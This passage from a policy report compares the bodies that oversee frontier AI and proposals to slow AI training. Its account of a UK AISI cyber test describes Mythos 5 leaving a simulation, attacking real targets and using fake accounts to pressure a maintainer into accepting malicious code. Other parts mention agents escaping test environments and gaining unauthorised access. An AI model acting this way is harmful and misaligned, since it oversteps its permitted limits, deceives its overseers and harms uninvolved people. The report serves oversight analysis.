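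A deadline limits the delay, but the law must specify what happens when an agency misses it. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models through if developers may then proceed, and will hold up harmless ones if they must keep waiting. Congress could let the agency extend the deadline once, for a stated reason, as it did for new drugs in 1938.

Officials could abuse the power to refuse a licence, for example by delaying a company that had criticised the government or favouring one whose owner was an ally. Anthropic proposes several protections, including equal treatment of models with equal capabilities and quick review by a court. One option would let the agency act only on the failures and findings listed in the framework, not on its own assessment of risk. This would make abuse harder. But in the example of the March release, if the company and its evaluator had both missed the danger,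 the agency couldn't act on what its own scientists had found unless it could also show that the evaluation was defective.

Officials have discretion over frontier models even without a licensing law. In June 2026 the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model. Bullock argues that the government was improvising with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still restrict a model by citing another ground, such as foreign policy.

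### Open models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, study and change them. A licence for such a model is hard to revoke, since copies remain on other people's computers. An agency would therefore want stronger evidence before allowing such a release, and might never allow one for the most capable models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected to the 2023 proposals in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that controls on developing and sharing powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and that the law should instead regulate how people use AI.

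The usual reply is that a high threshold, as OpenAI proposed in 2023, leaves most open models alone. That protects researchers who work with small models, but not anyone who wants to publish a model at the frontier, where Howard's worry about concentrated power is greatest. Regulating use does little against a criminal who already has the weights.

None of the main federal proposals forbids open release. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights of an existing frontier model as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new report. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It appears not to cover someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the weights and was using them independently. An American licence would have no force over weights published abroad.

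## Who acts as a referee today, and with what powers?

In December 2026 several bodies each do part of a referee's job. They are the British institute that Sunak founded, outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, the auditors that six companies have promised the White House they will hire, the US government and the European Commission. Five questions help to compare them:

1. Can it see training runs while they are going on?
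2. Can it test a model before release?
3. Can it publish its concerns?
4. Can it stop a model?
5. Can it act without the developer's consent?

In 2023, Sunak wanted the first two powers, and Musk thought the third would achieve a lot by itself. The fifth affects all the others, because a company that voluntarily gives an evaluator access can also withdraw it.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The Labour government renamed Sunak's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a research organisation within the science and technology department. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, its role is to evaluate what frontier models can do and reveal risks before the models reach the public.

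Companies were slow to give the institute access to unreleased models. Politico reported in April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley summit, that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to that. Access improved later in the year, when the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

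The institute still relies on the companies' goodwill. Sunak considers this one reason the companies trust it, but it also lets developers decide which models the institute receives, how early and for how long. The institute has no right to be told when a training run begins, and it can't order a company to delay a release or fine one that refuses a test.

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and in the King's Speech that July the government said it would seek to legislate. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

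The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted to replace it with a broader bill that was at least a year away. The institute still had no statutory power to access models when MPs on the business committee reported in November 2026. Kyle's version would have changed the answer to the fifth question for testing but, as he described it, would not necessarily have allowed the institute to stop a model.

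### The institute's July 2026 test

The institute can publish its findings, and in the summer of 2026 it had a serious one to report. Its staff had given several models a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. They left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to test the models' full capabilities.

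On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The data went out through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Staff then reviewed the 122 runs of the challenge and found ten in which a model had left the simulation and targeted real people and organisations.

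The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, as Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* also reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 43 Mythos 5 runs, of which nine, or about one in five, went wrong. The other models together therefore had one such run in 79.

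In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

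The institute published its first report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It named both models and acknowledged that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. On 23 October AISI (2026) published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked. Anthropic published its own investigation the same day, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute's researchers describe their experiments in Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the scenario in a simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but its grounds for this were invalid. If it had sincerely believed that nobody was real, the attack might have been an honest mistake. Two results count against that explanation:

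- Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.
- The model often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. This makes it hard to tell how much better than older models they would behave outside a test.

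This is the best available case for Musk's view that an observer without enforcement powers can be useful. A government body found a fault in a leading model and told the public within a week, and the developer investigated. The institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default, and it is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. By the time of iTnews' article, it had searched about 40,000 older test transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed.

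But the institute could not have made Anthropic restrict Mythos 5 or hand over its training records. It also learned of the attack on the maintainer partly because its own containment had failed. The institute cautioned that the test conditions don't reflect commercial use of the model. This is true of the task and the open internet connection, but less true of the missing filters, because Anthropic also omits them for the customers it invites to use Mythos 5 for defensive security work. Fable 5, a related model that is generally available, has the filters built in.

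### Evaluators inside the companies

The institute usually tests models from outside. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and so might see an unreleased model, a failed experiment or an argument among engineers about whether a model is ready. In his September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that they have started work and proposes making them one of five elements of a federal law.

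On 15 October, Anthropic described the terms for its outside evaluators in a post called *An update on independent evaluators*. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received employee-like access. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

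OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors:

- METR, which therefore works inside both companies
- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who use and test them
- Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models

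Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These rights are broader than those of most consultants, who usually need their client's approval to publish anything. Their value depends on what the companies remove. If an evaluator found, a week before release, that a model had sabotaged one of its own safety tests, Anthropic could remove details that would help an attacker but could not suppress the finding. OpenAI could also ask the evaluator to wait a month, which would delay the report until three weeks after the release. The evaluator could refuse, but one who hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree.

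Preparing for outside review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests after learning that Claude models might have reached the internet. The company found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to someone else's systems. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed. That set contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

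The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no further case as serious as the first four. Anthropic, not METR, noticed the missing transcripts, and it did so before METR's staff received employee-like access. But Anthropic might not have noticed them if it had not had to show its records to someone else.

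An embedded evaluator also depends heavily on the company's tools. Six people each reading 200 transcripts a day would need 21 years to read the 9.2 million flagged ones alone, so they have to rely on automated searches. Here, the model doing the second search came from the same family as the models under suspicion. The evaluators could check a random sample by hand, which would reveal a common problem but probably miss one that occurred four times in 481 million transcripts. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American), raises the wider problem that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

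Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners leaves out the legal force that Karpf considers essential to examiners' work. METR has only an agreement with Anthropic. If METR's staff concluded that a training run was dangerous, they could tell the company's leaders and then, subject to redactions, the public, but they could not halt the run.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI promised President Trump that they would submit to outside audits. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text. Microsoft and Amazon, which both own very large computing clusters, did not sign.

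Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer should set up:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
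3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law, but it creates no legal duty now. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

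The first layer covers training, so an auditor who checks it thoroughly would learn about training runs. But under the accord, the company chooses the auditor, who reports to the company's board. The accord gives the auditor no right to inform the government or the public. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That reading is generous, because an auditor could satisfy the third layer by visiting for two weeks and reviewing written procedures, without anything like an employee's access.

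The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*).

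The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

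The auditor arrives a month before the standards are due, which is slightly odd. It could help improve the standards, but at first it might have little to measure the company against. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for an auditor to finish its work. Still, the dates make it possible to check in January whether the companies have kept the simplest promises, such as hiring an auditor.

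The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, might become a referee. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. The president's science advisers are to write a report for the task force on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models.

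The task force also plans a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". But their first official meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what penalty a company would face.

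### The US government: voluntary tests and forced withdrawals

The government had already shown in June that it could stop a model, but Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed early that month, only invites developers to submit frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. King & Spalding describes the arrangement as voluntary. A company may decline the testing, and it can release its model even if the testers object. The order focuses on cybersecurity, while the British institute's work and the accord also cover other dangers.

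On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis Lawfare published in October, uses these events as its main evidence and treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

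Export controls normally govern what a company may send abroad, but sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States sometimes counts as an export too. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular technology or customer. It can sometimes act quickly by notifying a single company of a new requirement without first publishing a general rule.

Under the June order, a developer can release its model if officials do nothing, so the order is not a licence. But during the 19-day withdrawal, Anthropic had to wait until the government relented, which is how a licence works. The GPT-5.6 case falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI agreed to a request, but a company that knows the government can withdraw a model has good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

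The administration says there is no licensing system. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Trump vowed on the day of the accord not to "stifle" the technology. This position is defensible if the temporary restriction on one company's models is an exception and developers normally need no approval. But the administration has made that hard to check. The Information reported in early November that it was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

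Without published rules, a developer can't know which test results would lead to a restriction, how long it might last or what would end it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors equally. The June withdrawals show that the American government can act within days and without a developer's consent. A referee with written rules might have been slower, but Anthropic would have known what it had to prove before it could offer its models again.

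### The European Commission

The European Commission has the broadest published powers over frontier models. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for these models since 2 August 2026. The Act gives it four main tools:

- **Requests for information.** The Commission can demand the documents that a provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- **Evaluations.** If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
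- **Orders.** It can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
- **Fines.** A provider can face a fine for breaking its duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access.

The European Commission's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A developer could still refuse to hand over a model, since the Commission can't seize a computer in Texas. But refusing would be expensive, and the company might lose its European customers.

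The Commission sees less of the training itself. Providers should notify it of a run that will cross 10^25 FLOP, and it can ask for documents about the run, but it has no staff at the developer and no live view of a cluster. It does not routinely test models before release and relies mainly on the providers' own evaluations. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they should also bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. The code allows exceptions, for instance if a provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

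The Commission may soon use its new powers. The Next Web reported that by mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

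The companies may argue that the Act does not apply to such tests. It exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. Anthropic's fourth case seems to fit, because it involved an early version of a model. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials and does not clearly cover a test that was meant to stay in a simulation and reached the internet by mistake.

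In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that a model can fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. The paper's example is OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, in which, by the company's own account, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, give this argument some support. One suggests that the rules do not apply to a model that its provider uses purely internally, provided that the use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its next product might fail the first condition, and one whose model breaks into someone else's computer might fail the second.

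If the exemption does cover these incidents, the Commission, the strongest public regulator of frontier AI, has little power over models until they are close to the market. This would be a large gap, because developers' most capable systems are often unreleased. If the exemption doesn't cover them, the Commission could examine how the companies contain models during research, which no other public body can currently do without the companies' consent.

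An investigation could also take a long time. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. AI developers release several generations of frontier models in that time. The Commission may be able to move faster against an urgent risk, but it has not yet shown that it can do so with AI.

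### The answers compared

The table's entry for the US government combines the voluntary tests under the June order with export controls, because the same administration uses both.

| | See training runs? | Test before release? | Publish concerns? | Stop a model? | Act without consent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | No right to | If the developer agrees | Yes | No | No |
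| METR at Anthropic | Yes, through employee-like access | Yes, by agreement | Yes, with narrow redactions | No | No |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within the agreed scope | Within the agreed scope | Yes, but OpenAI can redact and request delays | No | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | No stated right | No | No |
| US government | Not under the June order | Up to 30 days before, if the developer agrees | Yes, but it has withheld information on its framework | Yes, through export controls | Yes for withdrawals, no for tests |
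| European Commission | Receives notice and documents, no live view | Not routinely | Yes, except for trade secrets | Yes, in the EU market | Yes, backed by fines; unsettled for internal research |

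## Could a referee limit or slow training, at home or by treaty?

None of the bodies that supervise frontier AI today decides how fast the technology should advance. A developer that satisfied all of them could keep building stronger models as quickly as its chips allowed. Some people now want a referee to set the speed as well, which they call pacing. Pacing would hold back even a company whose models had passed every test, to give safety researchers and governments time to catch up, whereas a safety rule holds a company back only if something is wrong with its model or its conduct.

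Enforcing safety rules and setting the speed of AI progress overlap where officials can block a training run, since a strict enough safety standard would stop every developer. But to enforce safety rules, a referee has to judge models, while setting the speed requires predicting how much a given limit would slow progress.

### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. It also called for new regulators and the tracking of "large pools of computational capability", which is close to the BBC's supercomputer referee. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua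 Bengio and Stuart Russell. Musk also signed, seven months before he met Sunak.

No leading developer paused. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The letter also didn't explain how anyone would tell whether an unfinished model was more powerful than GPT-4. Musk announced xAI that July, and the company released its first model, Grok, two days after the Lancaster House conversation. Any company that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others, and nobody had the power to make them all pause.

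The idea came back in 2026, this time from inside the AI companies. In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. It thought all the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down". In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

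In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown to give work on preventing risks time to keep up. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia had come out against slowing down two days earlier.

Karpf accepts Amodei's point about the dangers of a commercial race but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. That is a fair reason to doubt voluntary promises, but a weaker reason to doubt a law, which would bind Anthropic whatever Amodei's motives were.

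Leicht (2026) explains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* why the term "pacing" caught on. In a pause, progress stops and later resumes, perhaps in worse circumstances, while pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it. He complains that nobody had settled what pacing would involve, so opponents could attack measures that supporters didn't want, and supporters could promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

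### Amodei's five principles

By the end of November there were more details. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. But he now wanted a federal law with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

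1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, must test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.
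5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators are tools for enforcing safety. The last two elements need a referee who sets the speed. The power to block training also goes well beyond the framework Anthropic published in June, which would let an agency restrict releases and models already in use but not stop a training run.

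To slow self-improvement, Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait. He concedes that AI already helps with AI research in many harmless ways, such as writing code to filter data, so the law has to set the limit somewhere between that and full automation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that leaves states free to go further in most areas.

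### Limits on runs, research and new models

The simplest way to slow training is to cap the size of training runs. A law could forbid any run above 10^27 FLOP, for example, and inspectors could find violations fairly easily because such runs need so many chips. But the cap would limit capabilities less as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then 16 months after the law began, a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 4 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. A company could also use all its other chips to find those better methods.

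In August the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published four other options. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, called them tentative and largely ordered them from the easiest to the hardest:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies could be required to use all their compute to serve customers until a better system was ready.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** A company might have to spend at least 70 percent on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. With limited exceptions, it would publish all code and results from the safety share. Competitors could read them, so it would gain little by using that share to improve its models.
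- **A limit on the models that do AI research.** Companies could use only models that had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A ceiling on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the government would set a maximum.

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk ceiling ideal if officials could run it well, because a company could then move faster by becoming safer. It is also the easiest to misuse, because the estimates are subjective. Their example ceiling would keep existential risk below 1 percent a month. A 1 percent risk every month would add up to about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99^12).

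### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap research compute and delay the use of new models for research. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, the same day as AB 1, the bill to strengthen California's existing safety law. SB 27's sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

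The bill applies to developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and meet its $1 billion spending test, which counts staff pay as well as compute. From 1 April 2027, they could use only a fixed percentage of their compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.

It would also have to wait after each change to a frontier model's weights before using the model for that research. Meanwhile, it could keep training and testing the model, serve it to customers, and use it for safety and security work. The bill still leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank, so nobody can yet work out how strict it would be.

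From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also limit progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute that must go to safety. Each violation could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue. That percentage is also still blank.

Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the sponsors, support the bill but describe several ways around it. The cap and the wait cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. They think a new model just under that limit could already outperform the larger models allowed after a wait of several months.

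If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would only match one from six months earlier that used 1.7 × 10^25. To beat one that used 6 × 10^25, the developer would need much faster progress in algorithms, or would have to train the small model on a large model's output.

A company could also let a start-up do research with its newest model and then benefit from the results. Companies would report their compute use every month, but independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state would largely have to take a company's word for how it used its chips.

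Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 too, though he says he would not have done so a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply such a law badly or too aggressively. Some OpenAI employees also support it, but one who posts as Roon has doubts about limiting shares of compute. A separate bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium in the package as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI.

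### A research-share cap in numbers

Dean and Larsen illustrate a cap with the invented company from their audit proposal. The company uses 66 percent of its compute to make models more capable, and the cap lowers that share to 20 percent. The 66 percent includes the 2 percent for customer use that feeds back into training. The table applies their percentages to a company with a million H100-equivalents.

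| Use of compute | Without the cap | With the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research and training | 640,000 | 190,000 |
| Customer use that feeds training | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Other customer use | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| Filters against misuse | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Other research, including safety | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

The company keeps all its chips running. It uses more than two and a half times as many to serve customers, and almost triples the compute for filters and other research. An auditor would have to check that it had not relabelled its capabilities work.

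The cap doesn't forbid a run of any size, but it makes large ones slow. Suppose the company put its whole research allocation into a single run of 10^27 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation:

- Without the cap: 10^27 ÷ (0.4 × 640,000 × 10^15) ≈ 3.9 million seconds, or 45 days
- With the cap: 10^27 ÷ (0.4 × 190,000 × 10^15) ≈ 13.2 million seconds, or 152 days

It would have no chips left for experiments during that time, so in practice it would choose a smaller run or wait longer.

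The effect of a fixed percentage also weakens as the company buys more chips. The cap reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company doubled its chip stock every year, its capabilities compute would return to 660,000 H100-equivalents after log₂(3.3) ≈ 1.7 years, still within the 20 percent limit. To keep slowing progress, the referee would have to lower the percentage regularly.

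*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how such changes affect capability, measured by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. The cap in Dean and Larsen's example would cut compute once without changing its later growth, so it would delay progress rather than permanently slow it. The model assumes that software improvements alone can't set off runaway progress, so its result is least useful for that scenario, which is the one many supporters of pacing worry about most.

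### How much time would the limits buy?

Anthropic has begun two small experiments. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). It has also promised not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training.

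In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of both with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate when AI would reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans. Dean and Larsen made a rough estimate for a research cap of 15 percent.

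| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
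| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 15 percent research cap from January 2027 | Very rapid progress driven by automated AI research | About a year (Dean and Larsen) |

The estimate for the six-week delay is so small because Anthropic postponed one run and continued its research. Its staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and prepare the new one, perhaps with some of the chips that pretraining would have used. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024, so delaying one leaves most of a developer's work untouched.

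The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers. If that model would make research 6 percent faster, getting it six weeks later sets the company back 42 days × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6 percent is an illustration, not a figure from Lifland's model, which he thinks slightly underestimates the delay.

A waiting period causes more delay because it applies to every model. Researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, so each wait sets research back by only a fraction of its length. But each late model also delays the next one, so a 60-day wait for each model could add up to 126 days of delay.

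Everything in the table comes from the AI Futures Project or its model, so its three sets of authors do not independently confirm one another. The project also wants much stronger measures, so it may be inclined to find small ones weak. Lifland says the estimates for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain. The explanation for the small effects is still convincing, because a limit that leaves most research untouched cannot slow it much.

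Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers a 14-day wait almost nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and argues that the driver should stop, not slow down a little. Even on his optimistic assumption of six further generations of models, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Amodei called the wait "a first small step", and a short trial can at least show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research.

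In a LessWrong post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that a cap on research compute slows progress at once, while a delay before deployment matters more once AI does most of the research. They would combine the two, as SB 27 does. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain about a year if all goes well, but worry that April 2027 may be too late. One member of the group thinks it is as likely as not that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May.

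### Lost benefits and unused chips

Slowing AI hurts people if better AI would have cured diseases or made them richer. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that nobody should slow AI lightly and proposes making any limit conditional. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research were too risky. If a company did such research, the government would encourage it to move resources elsewhere, for example into new applications of existing AI.

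A research-share cap reduces this harm in the same way, because the compute kept from research goes to customers. People would have more access to today's models while they waited for better ones. The wait would still hurt anyone whose illness needs a discovery that only a future model could make.

Critics also disagree about what would happen after a limit ended. Some fear an "overhang", in which chips improve and accumulate during the limit and developers can suddenly train much larger models once it ends. If a law capped runs at 10^26 FLOP for two years, while hardware and budgets would have let the largest runs grow fourfold a year, developers could train with 16 times as much compute on the day the cap ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this would cause rapid progress only if someone lifted or evaded the limit suddenly and developers could then catch up to where they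 would have been without it. A referee could avoid the jump by raising the cap gradually.

The opposite fear is that AI progress would never recover from a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous writer argues that investment drives recent progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would scare off investors for a long time. The writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of human extinction.

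A total pause could plausibly have this effect if companies had large debts and nothing new to sell. A research cap is less likely to, since companies would still earn money from customers using their chips. The two feared outcomes are also unlikely to occur together, because developers whose investors had left could hardly afford a sudden burst of enormous training runs.

### Progress through better algorithms

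Limits on compute work less well if researchers can find important ideas with few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. The compute needed to develop the compute-heavy ones doubled every year. But developers limited to eight H100 chips could still have made about half of the improvements.

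Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains depended on scale, so the half of improvements that needed little compute may have contributed less than half of the progress. Still, a cap high enough to spare ordinary businesses would leave plenty of room for algorithmic research. Delaying the use of new models for research would address this more directly, by limiting the AI workers available to look for better methods.

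### Can the United States afford to slow down?

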